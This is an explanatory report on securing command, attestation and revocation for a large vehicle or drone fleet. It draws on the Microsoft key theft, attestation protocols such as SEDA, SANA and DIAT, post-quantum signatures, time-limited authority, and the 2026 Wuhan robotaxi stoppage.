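The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June. The next day, a detection rule written by its own staff produced several alerts. The rule used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took about ten days to work out that someone was forging tokens. It then cancelled the key and cleared the credentials that other systems had stored based on that key. The intruders almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to regain access, which suggested that the cancellation had worked.

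Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, but nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a computer crashed. It had not found a crash file containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board considers a theft by unknown means far more serious than an explained one, because the owner cannot tell whether the thief's way in is still open. Microsoft believes, without specific evidence, that the theft was connected to an intrusion into its network between April and August 2021. If so, the thieves may have had a working key for nearly two years before they used it on these mailboxes.

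An outsider with a stolen order key for the invented fleet could likewise send orders that pass every cryptographic check, so the vehicles could not tell them from real ones. If each vehicle reports the orders it has received, the agency might detect the forgeries by comparing those reports with its stations' records of the orders they sent. An order that appears only in a vehicle's report suggests a forgery. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had a similar opportunity to detect the forged tokens, because they did not match the way its own system generated tokens.

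The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. It blamed the company for stopping completely instead of automating the work. That criticism seems fair, but the outage also shows why organisations put off replacing keys. A mistake in replacing the invented fleet's keys could leave 1,024 vehicles unable to recognise any order. The agency could limit the risk by changing the keys of 16 vehicles first, as with a software update, and by keeping the old key valid until the new one has worked.

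### When the algorithms get old

A key can also become unsafe without anyone stealing it. The security of RSA, one of the oldest and most common methods for digital signatures, depends on the difficulty of factoring. The public key contains a very large number, the product of two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can compute the private key. People measure the strength of an RSA key by the length of that number in bits.

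From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

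In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found with guidance from human experts. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) explains that one gets past older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Bulk factoring would be a problem for a fleet with a separate 1024-bit key in each vehicle, since an attacker would presumably no longer have to do the full work of factoring for every key.

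US standards stopped allowing 1024-bit RSA for new signatures more than a decade ago, so new equipment should not use it. But vehicles and industrial machines stay in service for a long time, and an owner may not know which algorithms its older ones use. These results do not affect MAVLink's message codes, which do not use RSA.

Longer RSA keys would resist this kind of attack, but a large quantum computer could break RSA of any practical size. NSA (2024) therefore tells users not to rely on longer keys and names RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the family that includes Ed25519 and ECDSA, as the main algorithms to replace. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, must use NSA-approved quantum-resistant algorithms. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives 2035 as the deadline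 for all such systems. The NSA allows some exceptions, including waivers.

These dates are a useful guide for a civilian fleet, although they do not bind it. A vehicle that an agency buys in 2026 and keeps for 15 years will still be in use in 2041. The agency can usually use a software update to change the algorithm that checks orders. The key that checks the firmware is harder to replace because manufacturers often fix it permanently in a chip, so the agency has to ask about it before signing the contract.

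The new signatures are also long. One made with ML-DSA-87, an approved algorithm, takes 4,627 bytes, compared with six for MAVLink's code. In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a post on an ArduPilot forum, a developer describes attaching such a signature to an order and sending it through a common relay program. The relay rebuilt the message from the parts it recognised and dropped the signature without warning, so the drone received what looked like a normal unsigned order. This is one person's test of one program, but the length alone is a problem. A MAVLink message carries at most 255 bytes of content, so the signature would have to be split across 19 messages, and a radio that sends 57,600 bits a second would need about two-thirds of a second to transmit it.

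A station needs to send a signature of that length only when it first contacts a vehicle, to prove its identity. The two can then agree a fresh secret key by another quantum-resistant method, and the station can protect each order with a short code made from that key. Known quantum methods do not threaten 32-byte secret keys. If the whole invented fleet shared one such radio channel, the stations' opening signatures would take about 11 minutes to send.

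## How can a vehicle prove which software it is running?

The vehicle's own software checks its orders, so an intruder who replaces that software can leave out the checks. The altered software can also report the version number of the software it replaced, so asking the vehicle for its version doesn't prove what it is running. Attestation therefore relies on a small protected component that examines the rest of the vehicle's software and signs a report on it.

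*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in such a proof. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in January 2023 as an informational document, not an internet standard, and it leaves the message formats to other documents. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with known good values and issues a result, which the relying party uses to make a decision. In the invented fleet, vehicle 417 could be the attester, a server at the agency the verifier, and a control station the relying party, which gives the vehicle no tasks until the server has approved its evidence.

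In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the vehicle gets its result from the verifier and shows it to whoever needs it. In the background-check model, the vehicle sends its evidence to the control station, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model suits a drone that lands at a remote charging point with no link to the agency, though the result may be out of date by then.

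Manufacturers often supply the known good values. They also vouch for the protected component, usually by signing its public key. If the agency accepts both, a pass means only that the vehicle is running what the manufacturer intended. The agency can rely less on the manufacturer by computing the good values from a reproducible build. It can also keep its own list of 1,024 public keys, so that it doesn't accept every device the manufacturer has made.

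A vehicle can also be the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that dangerous equipment could accept commands only from devices that have passed attestation, so a drone might refuse orders from a control station with altered software. This check might not have helped the Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015, because the intruders used the ordinary control screens.

### Measured start-up

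A vehicle's computer starts in stages. A tiny program in read-only memory loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads the flight software. In measured start-up, each program computes a hash of the next one, called its measurement, before running it. No program measures itself, because an altered one could supply a false hash.

The measurements go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software cannot set directly. Dave, Wiseman and Safford (2021), in *SEDAT*, describe the process as a repeated cycle of load, measure, extend and execute. To "extend" a register, the chip combines the new measurement with the value already there:

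new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Suppose, in a toy version with two-digit numbers, that the register starts at 0 and the "hash" multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. Measurements of 31, 58 and 12 take the register to 31, then 75, then 37. If an altered middle program changes the second measurement to 59, the register goes to 31, 76 and 44. An attacker could bring the toy register back to 37 by making the last measurement 5, but finding such a number is not feasible with a real hash function. The altered program can add false measurements after it starts, but it cannot remove its own measurement, because the chip recorded it before the program ran.

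To check the vehicle, the verifier sends it a random number, which prevents the vehicle from replaying an old reply. The chip signs this number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The vehicle returns the signed reply and a log of the individual measurements. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then checks that applying the formula to the log produces the signed register values. The log needs no special protection, because an altered log would produce the wrong values. The verifier then compares each measurement in the log with the known good ones.

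A valid reply could still come from a counterfeit machine. Dave and colleagues note that many systems rely only on the key that signs the replies, which is created after the key the manufacturer burns into the chip. Their system therefore also checks the manufacturers' certificates for the chip and the rest of the hardware. They assume that the device and the verifier already share a secret, and they do not cover physical attacks.

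Small drones may not have room for a full TPM. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) lists the need for powerful hardware among the TPM's drawbacks. Cheaper designs put the measuring program in read-only memory and add a circuit that lets only this program read the signing key. Other methods use no special hardware and judge a device by how quickly it answers. According to *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), these often require the device to be only one radio hop away and to communicate with nobody else during the check. Those conditions would be hard to guarantee for a drone in flight.

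### Why secure boot is not enough

In secure boot, each program checks the digital signature on the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. This blocks unapproved software but does not report to the owner which software is running. Measured start-up records whatever runs, without blocking any of it.

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented fleet fixes a serious flaw in release 8 of its software. Release 7 still has a valid signature, so an intruder who reinstalls it could get past secure boot unless the vehicle also rejects older versions. With measured start-up, the agency would see the hash of release 7 at the next check. A fleet owner has good reason to want vehicles that use both methods.

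The known good values change with every update. If the agency installs an update in stages, its verifier has to accept two releases for several days. It also needs a record of which release each vehicle should have. Otherwise it cannot distinguish a vehicle that is waiting for the update from one that an intruder has rolled back to the old release.

A failed check can also trigger an automatic repair. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that restarts a device into a known good state unless the timer regularly receives fresh proof that the device is healthy, so malware can't block updates by preventing a restart. The timer would suit a parked vehicle much better than a drone in the air.

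### One check for the whole fleet

A single control station would need 102 seconds to check the invented fleet one vehicle at a time. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) proposed the first scheme for checking large groups, or swarms, by having the devices check one another. The verifier contacts one device, which contacts its neighbours, and so on until the devices form a tree. Each device checks the ones directly below it, adds up their results and passes the totals upwards with a report on itself.

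If each vehicle checks up to four others, a tree with five levels below the first vehicle can include up to 1,365 vehicles. At a tenth of a second per check, each vehicle needs 0.4 seconds to check its four. Vehicles on the same level can work at the same time, so checking the whole fleet would take about two seconds.

Asokan and colleagues built versions of their method for two small processor designs and simulated up to 1,000,000 devices. In their charts, checking a tree-shaped network takes less than 25 seconds with the slower processor and less than 1.6 seconds with the faster one. But they also estimate that the slower processor needs 57 seconds to make one digital signature, which the first device has to do in every check, so the 25-second chart seems to leave the signature out. If the devices form one long chain instead, the time grows in proportion to their number.

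The scheme assumes that attackers alter software but never touch the hardware, and that the network stays connected and its links don't change during the check. It counts a device that doesn't respond as compromised. The invented fleet would pass only if the first vehicle passed and reported that the other 1,023 had passed too. Since about ten vehicles are usually out of contact, the fleet would almost never pass. The agency would learn how many vehicles had passed, but not which had failed. Asokan and colleagues suggest adding a list of the failures, which makes the messages longer.

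They also suggest checking only a random sample. In groups of more than 100,000 devices, about 9 per cent would be enough to estimate the share of healthy ones to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. A smaller fleet needs a larger share, and the agency would have to check about 925 of its 1,024 vehicles, according to the standard sample-size formula, which also gives 9 per cent for 100,000 devices. A sample can also easily miss a single altered vehicle.

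#### Combining the signatures

SEDA requires every vehicle that passes on results to be trustworthy, so an attacker who extracts the keys from one vehicle could vouch for all the vehicles below it. *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) removed this weakness by having every vehicle sign its own report. Relays then merge the signatures into one, which anyone with the fleet's combined public key can check. A dishonest relay can drop reports but cannot forge them.

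The merged signature is 32 bytes if every vehicle has approved software, because they all sign the same message. Each vehicle with other software adds 32 bytes to the report, and each different version of that software adds another 20. If ten vehicles in the invented fleet had the same wrong release, the report would take 372 bytes and would identify all ten. Sending 1,024 separate 32-byte signatures would take 32,768 bytes.

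Ambrosin and colleagues report a time of 2.5 seconds for a simulated network of 1,000,000 devices. This figure presumably comes from their simulations with more powerful relays, such as cloud servers, because one signature takes 2.2 seconds on the small processor they used. SEDA was faster when all the devices were small. With the stronger relays, the gap narrowed to as little as 1.5 seconds, a modest delay in exchange for not having to trust the relays.

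#### Fleets on the move

According to *PADS* (2018), SEDA and SANA need every device to stay reachable throughout the check. The paper proposes a scheme for networks that keep changing. Each device checks itself with protected hardware and records which others it knows to be healthy, unhealthy or silent. It exchanges this record with the devices it meets. The records gradually converge, and the verifier can then collect the result from any one device. PADS records silent devices separately, so a drone that lost contact behind a hill would not count as compromised.

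*ERASMUS* (2017) lets devices measure their own software on a schedule and store the results until someone collects them. A drone could do this without a connection and hand over a history of its software after landing.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still treats intermittent links as a threat to reliable attestation, and adds that keys and verifiers may be difficult to manage for large numbers of drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists a protocol designed for drone swarms, but the other methods it lists were designed for networks of small connected devices in general.

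#### Noticing a captured vehicle

An attacker who physically captures a vehicle may be able to extract its signing key and forge its reports. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues designed the protocol *DARPA* (2016), not to be confused with the American defence research agency, to try to detect the capture itself. They assume that an attacker must switch a device off for a minimum time to open it, and cite estimates from several hours to weeks for the more invasive attacks. Every device regularly broadcasts a signed "heartbeat", which all the others record. If the interval between heartbeats is shorter than the minimum capture time, with some allowance for delays and inaccurate clocks, a captured device will miss at least one.

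The method can work even if only one device remains uncaptured, because the gaps will appear in that device's log. But in the invented fleet, each of the 1,024 vehicles would have to record the other 1,023, producing more than a million log entries per round. The method also assumes that a network path always exists between any two devices. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that lost messages and broken devices will cause false alarms, because they care more about not missing a capture. With about ten vehicles silent at any moment, the agency would get false alarms in almost every round.

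Another approach is to change a shared secret frequently. *slimIoT* (2018) describes a protocol called SCAPI, in which a leading device periodically distributes new session keys. A vehicle that someone has taken offline to tamper with misses the new keys and can no longer take part. This also excludes a vehicle that was merely out of range, which would need a safe way to rejoin.

PASTA is the most ambitious of these schemes. *A Practical Attestation Protocol for Autonomous Embedded Systems* (2019) describes it as fully decentralised and able to withstand arbitrary device failures. Its developers measured it on small devices and simulated networks with millions of devices. They reported that it was several orders of magnitude more robust than the best earlier protocols.

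### What the security claims rest on

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 protocols, including most of those above, and finds that most of their designers justified their security claims with only informal reasoning or a proof sketch. The protocols may still be secure, but a fleet owner cannot treat the claims as established. Designers also use the same words for different guarantees.

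Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish weak from strong correctness so that protocols can be compared. A protocol is weakly correct if every device it reports as healthy really was healthy. It is strongly correct if, in addition, every device it reports as unhealthy really was unhealthy. They tested one protocol, SIMPLE+, with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks, and found that it was weakly but not strongly correct. This is probably partly because SIMPLE+ counts silent devices as unhealthy, so an attacker can get a healthy device reported as unhealthy by blocking its reply. The test covered only two devices and up to two rounds.

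An owner can do without the strong property if a false alarm only leads to a wasted inspection. A more serious weakness of SIMPLE+ is that all its devices share the same two keys, so an attacker who extracts them from one device can forge healthy reports from every device in the group.

Under most of the protocols, a clean result means that each vehicle was healthy at some point during the check, but not necessarily that all of them were healthy at the same time. Malware could sit on vehicle 418 while the verifier checks 417, then move to 417 and erase itself from 418 before the verifier checks 418. Both vehicles would pass, even though they were never both clean at the same time. Only a handful of the 40 protocols are designed to prevent this, which requires all the vehicles to measure themselves at the same moment, using well-synchronised clocks or special hardware.

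Many attestation schemes depend on a central verifier. In *SCRAPS*, Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues describe this as a single point of failure and a particular problem when the parties distrust one another. For instance, a city and a drone company might both want to check a fleet, but neither might accept the other's server. SCRAPS moves the checking to a program on a blockchain, so the participants do not have to trust whoever runs it.

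*ESAU* (2026) uses an untrusted cloud service instead. Its definition of security is nearly the same as the one in SEDA 11 years earlier. A scheme is secure if an attacker who can alter the software of any device and read, change or send messages has only a negligible chance of making the verifier pass the swarm. The definition does not cover attackers who physically tamper with a device.

### When the stored code is genuine but the program misbehaves

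Most of these schemes hash the stored program. *DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can miss an attack. An attacker who exploits a fault in a running program can make it carry out its own instructions in an order its developers never intended. The stored code does not change, so its hash still matches. Control-flow attestation is designed to catch this. A protected monitor records the path the program takes through its instructions, and the verifier checks whether that path is permitted.

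Monitoring a complete flight program this way would overload a small computer, so DIAT monitors only the parts that matter for a particular exchange. Abera and colleagues give the example of three drones flying side by side on a search. The first detects an obstacle ahead and sends its neighbour a request to move over. The neighbour should move only if the position and sensor data behind the request are correct, so the first drone attaches a signed record of how its software produced and processed the data. The neighbour checks this record before using the data.

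In one prototype, built on the PX4 autopilot, only one of 13 running software modules handled GPS coordinates. Monitoring that module alone cut the running time by 95 per cent. The same study also included simulations of networks of up to 20,000 devices. In the arrangement that scaled best, the time grew slowly with the number of devices and stayed below 24 seconds, while other arrangements took thousands of seconds.

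DIAT assumes that sensor readings are correct and that nobody attacks the hardware. A drone with a spoofed satellite receiver would attach a valid record to a false position. The scheme also excludes attacks that change a number in memory without changing the program's path, which Abera and colleagues knew of no general way to detect. To keep the records short, DIAT counts the steps a program took but does not record their order, so it can miss an attack that only rearranges permitted steps.

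Ahmadi and colleagues found that only one of the 40 protocols, SADAN, applies control-flow checks to a whole group. SADAN builds on DIAT. A device that suspects another can ask a jury of other devices to examine it. If the jury finds the suspect healthy, it examines the accuser in the next round, which discourages compromised devices from making false accusations.

#### Judging vehicles by their behaviour

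Some researchers look for signs of compromise without hashing code. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes mixing small tests, such as flying quickly to a certain point, into a drone's real tasks. A manager then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the drone is working for an intruder. If that probability starts at 1 per cent, a response that is five times as likely from a compromised drone as from a healthy one raises it to about 5 per cent, so it takes several such responses to justify grounding a drone. Because a compromised drone can behave well during the tests, the proposal adds trust scores from neighbouring drones.

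Machine learning can check a vehicle's software faster, but it makes mistakes. *Swarm-Net* (2024) describes an earlier method, FeSA, that reached an average accuracy of 87 per cent in about a second. At that rate, it would misjudge about 133 of the invented fleet's 1,024 vehicles in every round. These methods are more useful for choosing which vehicles to inspect than for establishing trust.

### Changes between checks

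A vehicle can pass a check and be altered a minute later. Banks and colleagues say attacks that exploit this gap are among the most common against attestation, and that the usual defence is a random number the verifier sends with its question. But the random number only proves that the device replied after receiving the question. The vehicle can still be altered afterwards, and the measurements in its reply may be old. If a vehicle last restarted three weeks ago, its chip can sign today's random number together with start-up measurements from three weeks ago.

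Repeated measurement shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed, but if the schedule is predictable, malware can restore the original software before each check and return afterwards. Some protocols therefore choose the times at random, using a secret that only the protected hardware can read. Suppose each vehicle measures itself at random moments, every ten minutes on average. Malware that stays for 30 minutes has about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding every measurement. If it stays for only one minute, the chance is about 90 per cent. But an attacker who tried a one-minute intrusion on every vehicle in a fleet of 1,024 would leave evidence on about 97 of them.

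On small devices, attestation usually blocks all other work while it runs, because malware could use an interruption to move and avoid detection. A drone's flight controller corrects the motors many times a second, so it cannot pause for long. A designer might use a separate processor for the measurements, or limit full checks to times when the drone is on the ground. An attacker could also flood vehicles with attestation requests to keep them from doing other work, so the vehicles need to authenticate whoever sends a request.

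### Approved software with flaws in it

Attestation can confirm that a vehicle is running release 8 exactly as the manufacturer built it, but release 8 may contain a mistake or a hidden function. The compromised SolarWinds updates would have passed, because the supplier had signed and published them. The hash of an onboard AI model can show that the vehicle has the approved file, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves well.

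One response is to prove mathematically that the software has certain properties. DARPA, the defence research agency, tried this from 2012 to 2017 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its best-known test involved Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot on board. Engineers rebuilt the software of the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages the camera, around seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the computer's memory and equipment. Researchers had already proved that seL4's code meets its specification, including keeping programs separate from one another.

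In 2015 the programme gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the helicopter's systems. They started with access to one compartment, as if they had already broken into it, but could not get out of it to reach the flight controls. At the start of the programme, a red team had easily taken over the unprotected system.

This is strong evidence for the design, because the attackers had more access than most real intruders would. But the proof covered only the kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of code, so ordinary software inside a compartment could still have flaws. The kernel limits how far an intruder can get from there, and the proof of this holds only if the hardware behaves as the researchers assumed. The kernel would not stop a false satellite signal or a thief with a valid key. The programme also used attestation on an experimental small drone, according to *A Survey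 of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*.

#### Checking messages as well as code

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) builds on this design with DATUM, a tool that generates a program to screen the MAVLink messages reaching a drone. The researchers sent it messages from three attacks that misused the autopilot's own functions, for example with values outside safe limits, and it detected all three. Checking the autopilot's hash would have missed these attacks, because they did not need to alter any code.

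The researchers measured memory use and delay in an emulator, which imitates a drone's computer in software. The screening program added about 14 megabytes of memory use and a quarter of a millisecond of delay. The HACMS-style design underneath added more delay. Moving from ordinary Linux to that design raised the PX4 autopilot's delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, but ArduPilot's only from 3.4 to 3.8. The researchers judged that the drone could still be controlled reliably.

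*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) takes a related approach, checking whether each exchange of messages follows the rules of the protocol. In a simulated test mission, a control station uploaded 100 waypoints to each of the two autopilots. The checks added little delay, but it was large relative to the link's normal delay because both ends were on one computer. A real radio link typically takes 2 to 5 milliseconds, so the same added delay would matter less. Neither project's published measurements come from an aircraft in flight, where vibration, weak signals and a limited battery could change the results.

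### Attacks on the protected hardware

All these methods depend on a component that an attacker cannot alter or read. In autumn 2025, university researchers showed that this assumption can fail even for expensive processors. Their attacks, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to defeat protections in Intel and AMD server processors. In some cases the researchers obtained the keys that sign attestation reports and could then produce reports that passed verification although the protected software was not running safely.

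Intel and AMD responded that their protections were not designed to cover physical attacks of this kind. Most research on attestation also excludes them. The exclusion is reasonable for a computer in a locked and guarded building, but much less so for a drone that may land in a stranger's field, where whoever finds it can work on it for as long as they like.

The 2025 results are about data-centre processors and do not show that the chips in drones have the same weaknesses. They may still matter if a fleet's owner runs its verifier or stores its keys on a rented server, because anyone with access to the building might be able to attack the server.

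As with the keys for orders, giving each vehicle its own attestation key limits the damage from a capture to that vehicle. If the agency notices the capture, it can remove that key from its list. It can also treat any vehicle that has been missing for several hours as suspect and inspect it by hand before accepting its reports again, even if its first reply after returning is correct.

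## What can be known about a vehicle that is out of contact?

Suppose vehicle 417 passes an attestation check at noon, accepts an order and flies behind a ridge. At 12.20 the agency knows only the vehicle's condition at noon. At 15 metres a second, the vehicle could be anywhere within 18 kilometres of its last position, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. It could also be on the ground with its case open. Continuous assurance is a series of separate checks, and it covers each vehicle only up to the last good contact.

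A vehicle that stops receiving messages can't distinguish between a jammed receiver, a power failure at the control station and a decision by the agency to stop giving it orders. If the agency sends a recall and hears nothing, the vehicle may have missed the recall or its reply may have been lost. Acknowledging replies doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the last message sent is always unconfirmed. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no finite exchange of messages over an unreliable link can solve it.

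### Check-in signals

Vehicles and stations usually detect a lost link by sending each other heartbeats. According to MAVLink's documentation, systems on radio links usually send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five fail to arrive. Waiting longer would cause fewer false alarms but delay the response to a real loss.

A link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer close to a drone can drown out the station's orders while the drone's telemetry still gets through, so the operator's screen looks normal. The agency can detect this by having each vehicle report the last message it received, and counting the vehicle as in contact only if that message is recent.

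Heartbeats are also poor evidence of who sent them, since PX4 accepts unsigned ones. A check-in needs a signature and a fresh random number, as an attestation report does, before the agency or the vehicle can rely on it.

### Return, loiter, land or continue

The owner or manufacturer decides in advance how a vehicle will behave after losing its link. The PX4 autopilot, for example, can make a drone hold its position, return, land or cut its motors, or let it carry on.

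A drone that flies home can be inspected there, but it needs an accurate position to get there. In the Iranian engineer's account of the RQ-170's capture, the captors exploited this by feeding the drone false positions. Loitering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery, and a drone circling behind a ridge may stay out of contact until it has to land. Landing at once limits how far the drone can stray, though there may be a lake or a motorway underneath. Continuing the mission makes sense during a short gap, but in a long one the vehicle may carry out orders that the operator has since cancelled.

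Aviation regulators mostly ask that drones behave predictably after losing contact. EU Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or, failing that, to end the flight while reducing the danger to other people. In the United States, an unmanned aircraft that loses its link can transmit the code 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers that its pilot cannot direct it.

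The programmed response can fail. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

### Authority that runs out

Time-limited authority is permission to act that lapses unless the principal renews it. The idea comes partly from computer storage, where Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed in 1989 that a file server grant each computer a "lease" on its local copy of a file. Before changing the file, the server requests approval from the leaseholders. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire before making the change. A broken connection can therefore delay the change, but no computer keeps using an outdated copy. Gray and Cheriton found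 that short leases performed well in the system they studied.

Some website certificates work in a similar way. A certification authority can revoke a certificate early, but many browsers still accept the certificate if they cannot check whether it has been revoked. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, now offers certificates that last about six days. If a website's key is stolen, the authority can refuse to renew the certificate, and even browsers that never check for revocation will soon reject the old one. In the same way, a vehicle that has missed the revocation of a key can stop trusting that key when its certificate expires.

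In the invented fleet, suppose each renewal gives a vehicle 30 minutes of authority, and every vehicle requests one every ten minutes. Vehicle 417 sends a request containing a random number, and the agency returns a signed renewal containing the same number. The vehicle counts the 30 minutes from when it sent the request, so a delay in the reply doesn't extend its authority.

At noon the agency withdraws 417's permission, just as the vehicle goes out of range. If 417 last renewed at 11.51, its permission ends at 12.21. If it renewed a second before noon, its permission ends a second before 12.30. The permission can therefore last at most 30 minutes after the withdrawal, plus any clock error. A timer that is wrong by 50 parts per million would add only 0.09 seconds. The error could be much larger if the renewal gave the deadline as a time of day, because a clock running five minutes behind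 would add five minutes. False satellite signals, like those in the Baltic region, can also disturb a clock.

The rule also stops healthy vehicles. If someone jams the whole fleet from noon and the renewals were evenly spread, the first vehicles lose their authority at about 12.20, half by 12.25, and all 1,024 by 12.30.

The table compares three periods. It assumes that vehicles fly at 15 metres a second and request renewal three times per period, and that each exchange takes a tenth of a second of a station's time.

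| Authority lasts | Longest a withdrawn permission survives | Longest a jammed vehicle keeps working | Distance flown in that time | Station time per hour for renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4.5 km | 61 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 27 km | 10 minutes |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 324 km | 1 minute |

The second and third columns are identical because the vehicle applies the same timer in both cases. Cutting the period to five minutes lets the agency revoke authority much faster, but a jammer then needs only five minutes to stop the fleet. Ordinary bad reception would also stop vehicles more often. With a 30-minute period, a vehicle loses its authority only after three failed attempts in a row. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, that would happen about once a week across the fleet. The real rate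 would be higher because hills and tunnels cause longer gaps in reception.

The agency can set a different period for each kind of action. It could let a vehicle fly home at any time, accept new tasks for 30 minutes after a renewal, and release a payload only within two minutes of it. This puts the tightest limits on the most dangerous actions without causing a drone to crash when its permission lapses.

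An intruder who has replaced the vehicle's software can remove the timer. Expiry then helps only if other equipment also checks it, such as a charging point that refuses vehicles with lapsed certificates. The agency can also require the vehicle to pass an attestation check before each renewal. But the whole fleet then depends on the renewal service, and a half-hour failure there would stop every vehicle.

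### The Wuhan stoppage

A mass stop can be disruptive, as it was in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Investigators have not publicly established that a lost link caused the stop. A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other cars hitting some of the robotaxis from behind.

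The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one man was stuck on an elevated ring road and that his trip took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. His calls to customer service went unanswered. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause.

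#### What is known of the cause

That message is the closest Baidu has come to a public explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a breakdown in communication with the company's central system more than a fault in the driving software, though this was an expert opinion rather than a finding.

Two later reports are more definite about the cause than their evidence allows, since neither cites an official finding. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the event, says the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their programmed emergency stop. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) also calls it a cloud failure. A Wuhan transport official promised in April that the authorities would publish their conclusions, but in early September Baidu still had not disclosed the cause or its repairs,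 according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

We can't settle the question from the number of cars either. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in the city. If most of them were driving that evening, a complete loss of the central system should have stopped far more than 100, unless some cars could go longer without contact than others. But neither the number on the road nor the full number that stopped is public.

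A mass stop can also happen while the link works. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and robotaxis from the American company Waymo sent its staff requests to confirm what to do. The Next Web reports that the surge of requests overwhelmed the system and dozens of cars stopped where they were. A fleet owner who wanted a person to approve every renewal would risk the same bottleneck. With renewals every ten minutes, staff for the invented fleet would have to approve about 102 a minute.

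#### The permit freeze and new rules

In late April Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that China had stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human intervention. Companies could not add to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities, according to the article, which The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended, but existing services elsewhere continued. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

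The freeze lasted almost three months. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes a gradual return in July, at first only for tests. Apollo Go was back in parts of Wuhan by early August. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced a permit to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory national standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027. One of its drafters said that a car at this level of automation should aim to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, according to 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026). According to the 100-day commentary, the draft submitted for approval required the car to rely on its own onboard systems when communication was unstable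 or remote help failed.

Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. An operator can manage this for one car, but could need 100 crews if 100 cars were stranded at once.

### Jamming and the military dilemma

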